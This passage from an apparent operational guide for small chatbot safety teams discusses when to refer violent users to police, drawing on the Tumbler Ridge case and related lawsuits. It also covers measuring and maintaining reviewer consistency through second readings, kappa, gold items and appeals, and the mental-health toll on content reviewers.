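
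Notifying a parent could make things worse if the parent is the danger, as when a girl tells a chatbot that her father hits her. A reviewer should check what the user has written about the person who would receive the notice. The risk is lower when users choose the contact themselves, as in OpenAI's Trusted Contact scheme, but a man may have chosen his girlfriend last year and now be threatening her after a breakup.

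A charity whose users don't log in has nobody to notify, but its chatbot can still suggest that the user contact a friend and offer to help write the message.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Canada described scenes of gun violence over several days. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and people reviewed it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described what followed in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February 2026. The reviewers had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but did not tell the police, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold.

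OpenAI staff apparently disagreed about whether to alert the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some saw signs of possible real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it. A spokeswoman told the Journal that a referral would have required a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

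On 10 February 2026, according to the authorities, the user, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and a member of staff at a school, injured about two dozen other people and killed herself. OpenAI contacted the police after learning of the attack. Once her name was public, the company discovered that she had used a second ChatGPT account and told the police about that too.

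OpenAI had by then loosened its criteria. O'Leary writes that they now allow for users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would refer the same user if it found that account today. The threshold is still an "imminent and credible" risk, so the main change is in the evidence reviewers need.

O'Leary also writes that OpenAI began refining the criteria with outside experts "several months ago", so the new version may have been in force before the shooting. If it was, reviewing old bans again might have led OpenAI to refer the account in time. She does not mention any such review.

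In April, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman apologised to a Canadian town for not alerting the police. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*, reports that the premier of British Columbia called the apology "grossly insufficient". The premier had already asked for a national threshold at which AI companies must report a user, and where there isn't one, a small team has to set its own.

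### What the lawsuits allege

In September 2026, people who had been at the school during the shooting filed 30 complaints against OpenAI and Altman. Their main new allegation is that OpenAI's investigators found a "credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled them (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). One complaint makes part of this claim "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but does not know it first-hand.

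Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says that public relations played no role in the decision and that it is "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs took part. The investigators report to Kwon. In the statements Bond quotes, Kwon does not address whether the investigators recommended a referral.

Nobody disputes that OpenAI's software flagged the account eight months before the attack, or that OpenAI's staff read the messages. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI failed in deciding what to do about the account, rather than in detecting it. OpenAI did miss the second account, but a better detector would not have changed the decision about the first.

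A woman who is suing OpenAI in California describes another failure of this kind. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she says the company deactivated her stalker's account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. She says a human safety team reviewed the account the next day and restored it, even though it contained a conversation titled "Violence list expansion" and chats that named people he was targeting. Prosecutors later charged him with four felonies, including communicating bomb threats. If her account is accurate, the reviewers overturned a sound automated decision.

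### A form for difficult decisions

These cases suggest what a team should put on the form a reviewer fills in to escalate a case. The suggestions are inferences, and there seems to be no test of whether such a form leads to better decisions. Suppose, for example, that the fired man had asked about ammunition two days before he asked when his old firm's car park empties.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
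| Has he broken a rule? | No |
| Could someone get hurt? | Possibly his former manager |
| Target, means and time | Target implied, asked about ammunition, no time given |
| Innocent explanation | He wants to collect his tools, and he may be a hunter |
| Other accounts | None found |
| Each person's view | Reviewer: call the police. Colleague: wait |
| Decider and deadline | The founder by 3 p.m., then her deputy |
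| Decision and reasons | To be completed by the decider |
| Next look | Monday, or at his next message |

Reviewers need to answer separately whether a user has broken a rule and whether the user is dangerous, because a user can be dangerous without breaking a rule. The fired man, for example, has broken none. Someone who uses the chatbot to write scam emails has broken a rule but threatens nobody's life. If the review form covers only rules, a reviewer may ban a violent user and consider the case finished. Separate questions would not have been enough in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI says its review covered both.

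The form should have room for a target, means and time, but not require them. Suppose that 60% of users planning an attack name a target, 50% mention a weapon and 30% give a time. If these are independent, a team that required all three would refer only 9% of those users (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.3). In reality, someone who reveals one detail is probably more likely to reveal the others, but the requirement would still exclude many real cases.

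OpenAI and the plaintiffs disagree about who made the decision in June 2025. A form naming the person responsible for each decision would settle such a dispute, and would also keep cases from waiting because everyone thinks somebody else is handling them.

As with missed flags, one reviewer's concern should be enough to bring a case to the decider, although this also produces more false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly raise concerns about 10% of harmless cases, and their errors are independent, at least one will raise a concern about 27% of those cases. That rate is acceptable when a concern leads to a short meeting, but not when it leads to a police visit, so one reviewer's concern should be enough to start a discussion but not to decide the outcome.

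A deadline might have shortened the days Anthropic took to report the threat to its chief executive, but a deadline only helps if the team has agreed what to do when it passes. Automatically closing the case or calling the police would be dangerous, so passing it to a deputy is safer. The form should also record when the software flagged the conversation, when someone first read it and when the team acted, so that the team can see where it lost time.

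Each person should write down their view before the discussion, because otherwise the most junior one may just agree with the founder. Anyone who still disagrees with the decision should be able to take it to someone outside the team, such as a board member or a clinical adviser. Tim Marple, a former OpenAI investigator whom Bond interviewed, complains that the only people who look at AI companies' safety systems are those who make money from them. In a small company, the founder who decides whether to call the police would usually also have to explain that decision to customers.

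Before closing a violent case, the reviewer should search for accounts with the same email address, phone number, payment details or device. The software should repeat the search when new accounts appear and send any match to the reviewer who knows the case. These repeated searches require keeping some data about banned users, so the team should keep it only for serious cases and set a date for deleting it.

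When a team loosens its referral criteria, it should also reread the cases it decided not to refer under the old criteria. A small team will have few enough of these to reread in an afternoon.

### What happens after a referral

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or a little over two a day. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of the year, about 700 a day. The law requires American companies to report such material when they become aware of it, whereas a referral about violence usually depends on someone's prediction of what a user will do.

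Rijo points out that OpenAI did not disclose which countries the referrals went to or how many led to arrests. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) adds that the company did not say how many accounts it banned or paused. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to two news reports as support, one about a case in Florida and one about a case in Brazil. OpenAI chose both examples, so they cannot show how the other referrals turned out.

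According to news reports, a 25-year-old man in Florida began telling ChatGPT about a break-up in March 2026, and his messages turned into threats to rape and kill his former girlfriend. 박 (2026), in *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*, writes that he planned to wait for her in the car park of a sports facility and claimed to have bought several guns. His lawyer later said he owned none. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which passed the information to the local police.

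According to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which relays USA Today's reporting, in May federal agents handed two months of chat logs to the sheriff's office, and officers visited the woman to check that she was safe. She had saved screenshots of the man's harassing messages. The police arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking and a written death threat, and received eight years' probation instead of prison.

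This is good evidence that a referral can uncover a real danger. The police found evidence on the woman's phone that OpenAI could not see. A reviewer therefore needs only to show that the police have good reason to check before she refers a user, not to prove that he will act. By 박's account, the man wrote in March that he would kill the woman by the end of the month, but the sheriff's office did not get the logs until May. Neither report gives the date OpenAI told the FBI, so it is unclear who caused the delay.

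In the Brazilian case, police arrested a farmer they accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. Rijo reports that the farmer spent 54 days in custody, then was released with an electronic tag and ordered to stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI handed over the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. An officer who examined the Florida logs also found only the user's messages.

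The chatbot's replies can matter to both the police and the defence, because they may show that the user was role-playing a story or that the chatbot suggested part of the plan. A team should therefore send the relevant messages with the replies around them, and leave out unrelated conversations. It should ask a lawyer in advance what it may disclose in an emergency.

Anthropic's referrals have had mixed results. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a woman in Florida told Claude in September that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and wrote the next day that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, a human team read them, and the company told the police. Deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. She said she used AI like a "diary".

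By early September, the San Francisco police had not arrested the man who had threatened Anthropic's chief executive, according to Brinsa. Boguslaw, a critic of what he calls Anthropic's "pre-crime" approach, writes that the company refused to show the police the man's messages, citing internal policy. Withholding them protects some of the user's privacy, but it leaves officers to judge a threat they have not read. In South Korea, the police visited a man after Anthropic gave the FBI his messages about its headquarters. They found no dangerous materials, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*.

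In two of these three cases, the user had threatened Anthropic or its chief executive. This may only reflect which referrals journalists hear about. Still, people will find it hard to judge a threat calmly when they are its target, so a small team should ask an outsider to help decide such cases if there is time.

Brinsa complains that Anthropic does not explain in its policies who decides on a referral, how fast or by what threshold. The company's privacy policy allows disclosure when "reasonably necessary" to prevent serious harm to people or property, but users cannot tell from it when the company will disclose.

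### The case against referring more people

Most people who write violent things to a chatbot will never hurt anyone, so even after Tumbler Ridge, a company should not report every user who talks about shooting people. A referral gives the police a user's private thoughts, and officers who expect a gunman may arrive with their weapons drawn. Even if nobody gets hurt, the visit can frighten a family or lead to someone losing a job, and the company cannot undo that by apologizing.

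Users may also become more secretive. Someone who uses a chatbot as a diary may stop writing about violent thoughts after reading about the Florida arrest. The chatbot then can't calm her down or direct her to help, and the detector has nothing to flag. It is unclear how many people would react this way, but the risk is a good reason for the team to call the police only when a life is in danger and to tell users plainly when it would do so.

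The objection from hindsight is harder to answer, because everyone now knows what one user did eight months after her ban, but not how many others wrote similar things and did nothing. Some employees wanted to call the police at the time, which suggests that the danger was visible in advance. But staff may have argued just as strongly for referring other users who turned out to be harmless.

Whether to refer a user to the police depends partly on *p*, the chance that someone with that kind of conversation goes on to attack people. For a rough calculation, suppose a police visit prevents half of such attacks, and the team considers an attack 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken visit. A referral is then worthwhile when 0.5 × 1,000 × *p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above about 0.2%. The team should refer all such users if one in 100 would attack. If only one in 10,000 would, referring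 them all would mean 9,999 mistaken visits for an even chance of preventing one attack, so the team should look for stronger evidence before calling.

Attacks are too rare for a small team to estimate *p* from its own cases. OpenAI could come closer because it has far more users and could compare the accounts it banned for violence with later arrests and attacks that became public. The safety report it has promised for early 2027 would help other operators most if it included the cases its staff considered referring but did not.

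## Keeping review accurate over months and years

A team may agree in January on what justifies calling the police, and by June apply a different standard that nobody chose. This slow, unplanned change is usually called drift. Reviewers rarely notice it because they read one conversation at a time and seldom revisit decisions they made months ago.

### How judgements change

Review can become less consistent as rules and staff change. When a team rewrites a rule, one reviewer may apply the new version while another still works from memory of the old one. When a reviewer leaves a team of three, perhaps because of the conversations she had to read, the team loses a third of its experience, including exceptions she never wrote down. The team can limit the damage by recording which version of the rule each decision followed and by keeping a casebook of difficult conversations, with a sentence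 explaining each decision.

Criteria also change as people read. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine professionals set up automated checks on a language model's output. The model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants had up to 40 minutes to choose criteria and mark outputs as good or bad.

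Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they had not foreseen, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them at first failed any output that listed something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most entries be proper nouns. Another could not decide whether the model should list Nike when the tweet contained only the hashtag #Nike, and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Several participants went back and changed earlier marks. One instead twice failed an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier marks.

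This was a small study of a single session, and the participants had no written policy to follow, so it is better evidence of what happens in the first hour with a new rule than after a year. A team that wants a rule on emotional dependence, for example, should read 20 or 30 conversations before writing it, then judge the same conversations again under the finished rule.

A change in the mix of cases can also move people's standards. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) ran seven experiments with Harvard students to test how people judge what belongs in a category when clear examples of it become rare. In the first, the coloured-dot experiment mentioned earlier, 21 participants each judged 1,000 dots. For about half the participants, the share of dots from the blue half of the colour range fell from 50% to 6%, and they began to call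 some purple dots blue. The others saw a constant mix, and their judgements stayed the same.

The shift occurred even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, made the drop sudden, or asked people to be consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent participants seems to have weakened the shift but did not stop it. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer dots blue.

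The last experiment is the closest to chat review because people had to read. In it, 84 students decided whether to allow each of 240 proposed scientific studies. For some students, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, and these students began to reject more of the ambiguous proposals. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant as a remedy for itching when it would make them itch.

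Trained reviewers with a written policy may judge more consistently than students who had neither, but "worrying" is about as vague a category as "unethical". Suppose a chatbot team bans a group of accounts responsible for most of its fraud cases. Clear fraud becomes rare in the queue, and reviewers may start to label pushy sales letters as fraud. The team's chart would then show a steady level of fraud even though the real level had fallen.

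People who search images for rare targets tend to make the opposite mistake and miss more of them. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) suggest that feedback explains the difference. They analysed the answers of 51 people who judged the colour of dots, both with and without being told after each answer whether they were right. When the share of blue dots fell from 50% to 10%, people called more dots blue without feedback and fewer with it. Their ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed. A second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, gave similar results, except that people who had feedback first did not widen the category after it stopped.

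Chat reviewers get almost no feedback on ordinary decisions, so widening a category may be the greater risk in borderline cases, if findings from experiments with dots apply to conversations. A wider category can also be an improvement. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests, after a year in which both had turned out to matter. A team should make such changes deliberately and record the date and the reason.

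### Two people reading the same conversation

In a blind second reading, a colleague judges a conversation without knowing what the first reviewer decided. The video review system GAZE, described by Krishna and colleagues, includes this step. The software sends a fixed share of the suggestions that reviewers accepted to another person, and passes any disagreement to someone who settles it. Dubois and colleagues say the second person should ideally not know what result the team hopes for.

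Suppose two reviewers read the same 100 conversations.

| | Second reviewer: problem | Second reviewer: no problem |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: problem | 5 | 4 |
| First reviewer: no problem | 3 | 88 |

They agree on 93 of the 100, which sounds excellent. But both call nearly everything harmless, so they would often agree by luck. The first reviewer reports a problem in 9% of the conversations and the second in 8%. If they made these decisions at random, both would report a problem in 0.09 × 0.08, or 0.7%, of conversations and neither would in 0.91 × 0.92, or 83.7%. They would therefore agree 84.4% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieved:

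κ = (0.93 − 0.844) / (1 − 0.844) = 0.55

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. At 0.55, these two reviewers achieved only a little over half of the possible agreement beyond chance. At least one of them saw a problem in 12 conversations, but both saw one in only five of those.

The result is imprecise because it depends on so few conversations. The 95% margin of error around 0.55 is about 0.3 in either direction, so a team that measures 0.55 in March and 0.70 in April can't tell whether it has improved. Pooling several months of second readings makes more sense.

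Kappa also depends on how common problems are in the sample. Suppose two reviewers each recognise 80% of real problems and wrongly report 2% of harmless conversations, with independent errors. Their kappa would be 0.68 in the filtered queue, where 26% of flags are real, and 0.57 in the unfiltered queue, where 7% are. It would be 0.22 in a sample where only 1% of conversations contain a problem. A team should therefore compare kappas only between samples of the same kind, and should not adopt a target from somebody else's work.

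Experts disagree too. OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model responses from conversations about serious mental health situations, and they agreed on whether a response was desirable 71–77% of the time. How much of that agreement would be expected by chance depends on how many responses the clinicians approved of. At 74% agreement, kappa, which corrects for chance, would be 0.48 if each clinician approved of half the responses but only 0.19 if each approved of 80%.

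The clinicians judged the chatbot's replies, and agreement might be higher or lower when people judge whether a user is in danger. Still, three generalists should not expect to agree on 95% of hard cases. If they agree that often, the sample probably consists mostly of easy ones. When careful reviewers keep disagreeing about a conversation, the rule may be unclear, or the text may not contain enough information to settle the question.

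It is doubtful whether a second reading improves later decisions. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, cite a natural experiment at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which picked 5–10% of its draft opinions at random for a quality review. The review did not appreciably change how often a higher court sent cases back to the board. The quality reviewers could see the decision in the draft, so a blind reading might catch more errors. For now, the best reason for a chatbot team to read some conversations twice is to measure disagreement among its reviewers and correct wrong decisions.

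### Gold items and old borderline cases

Two reviewers can agree more and more while both drift from the rule. To detect this, the team needs a fixed standard to compare them with. Gold items, which are planted conversations with an agreed answer, seem ideal. The team can make them by having three people judge old conversations independently and keeping those on which all three agree.

But this method selects easy conversations, and drift mostly affects the hard ones. In Levari's experiments, people kept judging the bluest and most purple dots much as before but began to judge those in the middle differently. A reviewer could similarly get every gold item right even though her treatment of ambiguous cases had changed a lot. Gold items help show that someone has stopped paying attention or has misunderstood a rule, but they are poor at detecting drift.

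To check whether a reviewer's standard has shifted, the team can keep a fixed set of about 50 borderline conversations and have her judge them again every six months without looking at her earlier answers. Suppose she saw a problem in 20 of the 50 in January and in 28 in July, having changed ten from harmless to worrying and two the other way. If her changes were random, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so her standard has probably widened. A change in users' behaviour can't explain the difference because the conversations are the same.

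The team can then return to the old standard or write the new one into the rule. Reviewers may remember some of the 50, so the team should avoid the most striking cases. The exercise takes each reviewer about four hours at her normal reading speed. It is also a good first task for a new colleague, because every conversation she judges differently may reveal an unwritten rule that the others all follow.

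Telling reviewers whether they got a gold item right may change how readily they report problems, as Lyu's results suggest. If nearly all the gold items are harmless, most of the mistakes reviewers hear about will be false alarms, and they may become too reluctant to report a problem. It is probably safer to make about half the gold items real problems, the mix that reduced misses in the blood-cell field experiment, though with more false alarms.

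The team can learn only so much about one reviewer from a small number of gold items. A reviewer who gets five a week will have judged 65 after three months. If she was right about 52 of them, or 80%, her true rate is probably between 70% and 90%. That range is narrow enough to show when a reviewer is doing very badly, but too wide to rank colleagues fairly. Gold answers also go out of date when rules change. Somebody has to check every gold item that a new rule affects, or the team will mark reviewers down for following it.

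### Calibration meetings and reason codes

A calibration meeting is a regular discussion of cases on which reviewers disagreed. The two reviewers above disagreed on seven conversations in 100, which a team can discuss in half an hour. Dubois and colleagues advise using disagreements to find ambiguous categories, then clarifying the instructions or adding a level between "yes" and "no". They also recommend putting anything that affects what counts as a problem in the written criteria, with examples. Their advice is for researchers who test software on transcripts, and there seems to be no trial of whether such meetings make chat reviewers more accurate.

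As with escalated cases, everyone should write down their view before the discussion. Otherwise kappa may rise just because the other two have adopted the founder's standard. Inviting an outsider, such as a clinician, a few times a year gives the team a view that isn't shaped by its own habits.

Reason codes, such as the "fiction" label that reviewers can pick when they dismiss a flag, can also help the team notice drift. If the share of dismissals marked "fiction" rises from 20% to 35% in three months, users may be writing more stories, or reviewers may have begun to pick the label out of habit. Rereading 20 recent conversations with that label should show which. The list of codes has to stay short, because two people choosing from 30 codes will often pick different ones for the same conversation.

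The team can also compare its reviewers without any extra reading, because the software can use decisions already recorded. In a shared queue where each person takes whichever case comes next, all three should get a similar mix. Each reviewer reads about 1,270 flags over four weeks. If one confirms 26% of hers as real and another confirms 31%, the difference is probably not due to chance, which seldom produces a gap of more than about 3.5 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show who is right, and it doesn't work if one reviewer takes all the fraud cases.

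### What a team can learn from appeals

Suppose the team bans 300 accounts in a year, 30 of the users appeal, and it reverses nine of the bans. It can conclude that at least 3% of its bans (nine out of 300) were wrong. Wrongly banned users who never appealed can only make the true figure higher, so this minimum holds regardless of who appeals or why. Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, make this argument for large platforms. The team can't conclude that 30% of all its bans were wrong, because people with a good case may be more likely to appeal.

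A minimum number of errors is enough to show that a team has missed a target. If this team had a limit of 2%, or six wrong bans in the year, its nine reversals show that it exceeded that limit, unless at least three of them were mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform with a 3% limit that reverses 47,000 of a million removals. The platform could say it had kept to its limit only if more than 36% of those reversals were mistaken. The paper is theoretical and does not test the method on real records.

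The count of reversals is valid only if the second person applied the same rule to the same evidence. If a banned novelist sends in her manuscript as new evidence, the team should restore her account but label the reversal separately, because the ban may have been reasonable when the reviewer imposed it. The team should also count each reversal in the year of the ban, even if the appeal arrives the next year.

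A low number of reversals on appeal does not prove that the bans were sound. A team can reduce the number by refusing more appeals, and a colleague with the same training may repeat the original reviewer's mistake. Some users are also less likely to appeal, perhaps because they write poorly in the team's language. In a team of three, someone other than the original reviewer should decide each appeal, and if all three took part in the ban, someone outside the team should decide it.

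Nobody appeals against a dismissed flag, but the team can use complaints from users and their families in the same way to learn about missed problems. Suppose reviewers find 1,080 real problems in a month, and complaints lead to another 120 that the process missed. Recall can't have been higher than 1,080 out of 1,200, or 90%. In the running example, recall is actually 72% even if reviewers recognise every problem they read, so the 90% ceiling is correct but well above the true figure. The ceiling is valid only if the 1,080 include every problem the review process found, by any route.

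### What large platforms have kept doing

Large platforms have run appeals and quality checks for years, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires them to publish some of the results. According to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026), online services must publish data on their moderation at least once a year, and the largest must publish it twice a year. The reports must include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation.

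Transparency reports are still hard to use for judging whether a platform has become more accurate. Common templates only took effect in July 2025, and earlier reports differed widely in format and method. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports to use the templates, covering the second half of 2025. The table gives some of the figures that platforms reported for their automated moderation.

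| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% |
| TikTok | 92% | 98% | 94% |
| X | 99% | 99.8% | 99% |
| YouTube (users' content) | 99% | 86% | 0.15% |

Facebook reported perfect accuracy for systems that, by its own figures, missed almost half of what they should have caught. YouTube's recall is so low that it must be counting something different from what X counts. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the law requires platforms to explain their method but does not define accuracy. A platform could have people recheck a random sample, or it could count as correct every decision that nobody overturned on appeal. With the second method, refusing more appeals would make the platform look more accurate.

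Some of the basic counts don't match either. YouTube reported taking 30 million actions on its own initiative under its terms of service, but the EU's database of individual moderation decisions contains only 170,000 of them. Trujillo and colleagues conclude that many problems found in earlier studies remain unresolved. The reports are good evidence that platforms still measure precision and recall, but they don't reliably show how well the platforms moderate.

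The appeal figures are more informative but no easier to compare over time. The European Commission counts 165 million decisions that users have appealed to the platforms themselves since the Act began to apply, of which the platforms reversed 30%. For the second half of 2025 alone, Kieran Maynard calculates from official data that they reversed 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The higher rate may not be a real increase, because Maynard includes partial reversals and can count only companies that disclosed outcomes. Google Search, for example, reported 17.8 million complaints without giving the results. Even a real increase could come from worse decisions, more lenient appeal reviews or users with better cases.

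Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. Pingen's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* reports that these bodies have reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform in 52% of the disputes they resolved. TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* reports that one of them, Appeals Centre Europe, overturned platforms in more than three-quarters of its decisions between November 2024 and August 2025. Some of these decisions favoured the user because the platform had not sent the content, so the rate partly reflects how well platforms cooperated. The centre's next report covers April 2025 to March 2026, which overlaps the first period by five months, so comparing the two would partly compare the same cases.

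Appeals have corrected nearly 50 million individual decisions by the Commission's count, but these figures don't measure whether platforms learned from the reversals and made fewer mistakes afterwards. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group, instead has its members' safety practices assessed for maturity. A company can do well in such an assessment by having an established, documented process, even if nobody has tested whether the process leads to better decisions.

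Platforms have replaced much of their human moderation with AI. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, TikTok said automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content without prior human review, and that it later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. If these shares apply to all 112 million removals in TikTok's report, about 2.5 million automatic removals were mistaken. Agarwal and colleagues write that software now decides nearly every case unless the law requires a person, and that people have moved from deciding cases to measuring quality.

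No one seems to have published a comparison of a platform's errors before and after it replaced moderators with AI. The change does suggest which tasks humans will keep doing longest. A chatbot team that lets a model decide more cases will have fewer people who might notice a mistake, so it will depend more on second readings, samples and appeals.

### What two or three people can keep up

The table estimates how much time the checks would take the team in the example, assuming just under five minutes per conversation and half an hour per appeal.

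| Practice | Hours per week for the whole team | Evidence that it keeps review accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Reason code for every flag | 0.8 | Continued use only |
| 20 blind second readings | 1.6 | Outcome data from veterans' appeals, where a similar check had no effect |
| Five gold items per reviewer | 1.2 | Outcome data from image tasks, with mixed results |
| Half-hour calibration meeting | 1.5 | Recommendation only |
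| 50 borderline cases, twice a year | 0.5 | No direct test, only an inference from laboratory experiments |
| About 30 appeals a year | 0.3 | Outcome data on corrected decisions, none on later accuracy |

The total is about six hours, or 5% of the team's working week. Reviewers have no spare time, so they would have to read about 15 fewer of the 60 unflagged or dropped conversations they sample each day. That is a reasonable trade-off as long as they keep the ten chosen purely at random.

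A team that can't spare six hours should start with the appeals and reason codes, which take about an hour together. Next it could have a second reviewer read five conversations a week, and the team could discuss any disagreements informally. Gold items can wait, because somebody has to write and update them, and a team of three will often notice a careless colleague without them. A team of two has nobody to break a tie, so it needs an outside adviser to consult on a few anonymised cases a month.

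No study seems to have recorded which checks small teams abandon first, but they are probably the ones nobody notices are missing. A banned user will write again if nobody answers her appeal, and software can keep a flag open until a reviewer enters a reason code. But if the team skips its second readings, nobody complains and the queue gets shorter. The half-yearly borderline set is probably the most likely to be dropped, since one busy week in July can postpone it until January.

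Checks are most likely to lapse when a reviewer leaves. With hourly breaks, the remaining two can read about 830 flags a week, but the filtered queue brings 952. They will drop everything except the flags, just when the team has lost a third of its experience and is about to train a newcomer. It would be better to leave some low-risk flags unread for a few weeks and keep giving five decisions a second reading, particularly the new reviewer's.

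The software can mix second readings into the ordinary queue without marking them. Reviewers then do the check as part of their normal work and can't read more carefully for the test, because they don't know which conversations belong to it. In a bad week, it is better to cut the number of second readings from 20 to five than to stop, because it is easier to expand the check later than to restart it.

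Platforms publish their error figures because a regulator requires it. A small team can create a milder obligation by sending a one-page report every six months to its board or an outside adviser, who will ask why if it doesn't arrive. The report would give the number of bans, appeals and reversals, the disagreements between reviewers, and the result of the borderline set.

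## How disturbing conversations affect reviewers, and what protects them

A second-stage filter makes the queue shorter but also more distressing, because it mostly removes harmless conversations. In the example, it raises the number of real problems that the three reviewers read each working day from 22 to 50, or about 17 per reviewer. Over a year, each reviewer reads some 3,700. Some false flags are also hard to read, such as a torture scene in a novel.

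Most research on how this work affects people is about social media moderators, who review many images and videos. It is the best starting point available, but its figures may not apply to people who read chats.

### The harms and how researchers measure them

*Secondary trauma* means trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering or violence. One common symptom is intrusive memories, which are pictures or sentences that come back uninvited. Eleven moderators who saw child sexual abuse material at work described a range of trauma-like symptoms in interviews for *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators* (2023). Moderators also report anxiety, poor sleep, cynicism and numbness. Numbness could also harm users, because a reviewer who no longer reacts to talk of suicide might dismiss a real case, though nobody seems to have tested this.

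Burnout is a more general exhaustion that builds up with continued exposure. *Content Moderator Coping Strategies* adds apathy and feeling unappreciated to the known effects.

Chat reviewers may also suffer from being unable to help. A reviewer might open a suicidal user's last message two days after it was sent, or refer a case to the police and never hear what happened. The standard questionnaires for trauma and depression don't cover this kind of distress, so surveys that rely on them can miss it.

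Researchers usually measure harm with questionnaires that have a cut-off score. A common one for depression has nine questions, and a score of 10 or more out of 27 counts as probable depression. A clinical interview takes longer but is more reliable, because a trained interviewer can ask what a person means by an answer. Under the American diagnostic manual, material on a screen can count as a cause of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) only if the person was exposed to it as part of their work.

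### How many reviewers come to harm

Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021) reviewed the research in *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators* and found no study that had measured how common PTSD was among moderators, so they drew on studies of journalists, emergency dispatchers and detectives. They also warned that news reports may feature moderators with symptoms more often than those without. Two of the paper's authors worked for TaskUs, a company that supplies moderators.

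Ruth Spence and colleagues at Middlesex University carried out two surveys. The first, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, found more distress among moderators who saw distressing content more often. In the second, just over a quarter of 160 workers at one international company had moderate to severe distress, and a third had low wellbeing, according to Middlesex University's *New MDX study reveals impact of moderating harmful online content*. Surveying people only once can't show whether the job made them unwell.

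Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) added a comparison group, clinical interviews and a three-month follow-up in *I've Seen Enough*. They surveyed 166 moderators recruited through contractors, mainly in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. They also compared 19 moderators around Seattle with 26 people who labelled ordinary data or gave technical support. The table shows the share in each group with a probable or diagnosed problem.

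| Problem | International moderators | Seattle moderators | Seattle comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| PTSD, by questionnaire | 26% | 26% | 15% |
| PTSD, by interview | Not measured | 5% | 0% |
| Depression, by questionnaire | 48% | 42% | 31% |
| Physical symptoms such as headaches | 69% | 89% | 50% |
| Hazardous drinking | 18% | 11% | 38% |

The 42% depression rate does not by itself show that the job is harmful, because 31% of the comparison workers, whose job was much milder, also scored above the cut-off. They were also more likely to drink too much.

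Five of the 19 Seattle moderators scored above the PTSD cut-off on the questionnaire, but interviewers diagnosed only one with PTSD. The questionnaire may have picked up distress about other events in their lives, whereas the interviewers asked specifically about symptoms related to moderation. The interviewers still rated the moderators' PTSD symptoms as clearly more severe than the comparison group's, and found the moderators eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. These results come from very few people, and with one case among 19, the true rate of PTSD could be anywhere from almost zero to 26%.

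Selection could bias the results in either direction. People who feel unwell may be more willing to join a study that mentions mental health. But Gauthier and colleagues accepted only people who were currently doing the work and had done so for at least three months, which excluded anyone who had quit because of it.

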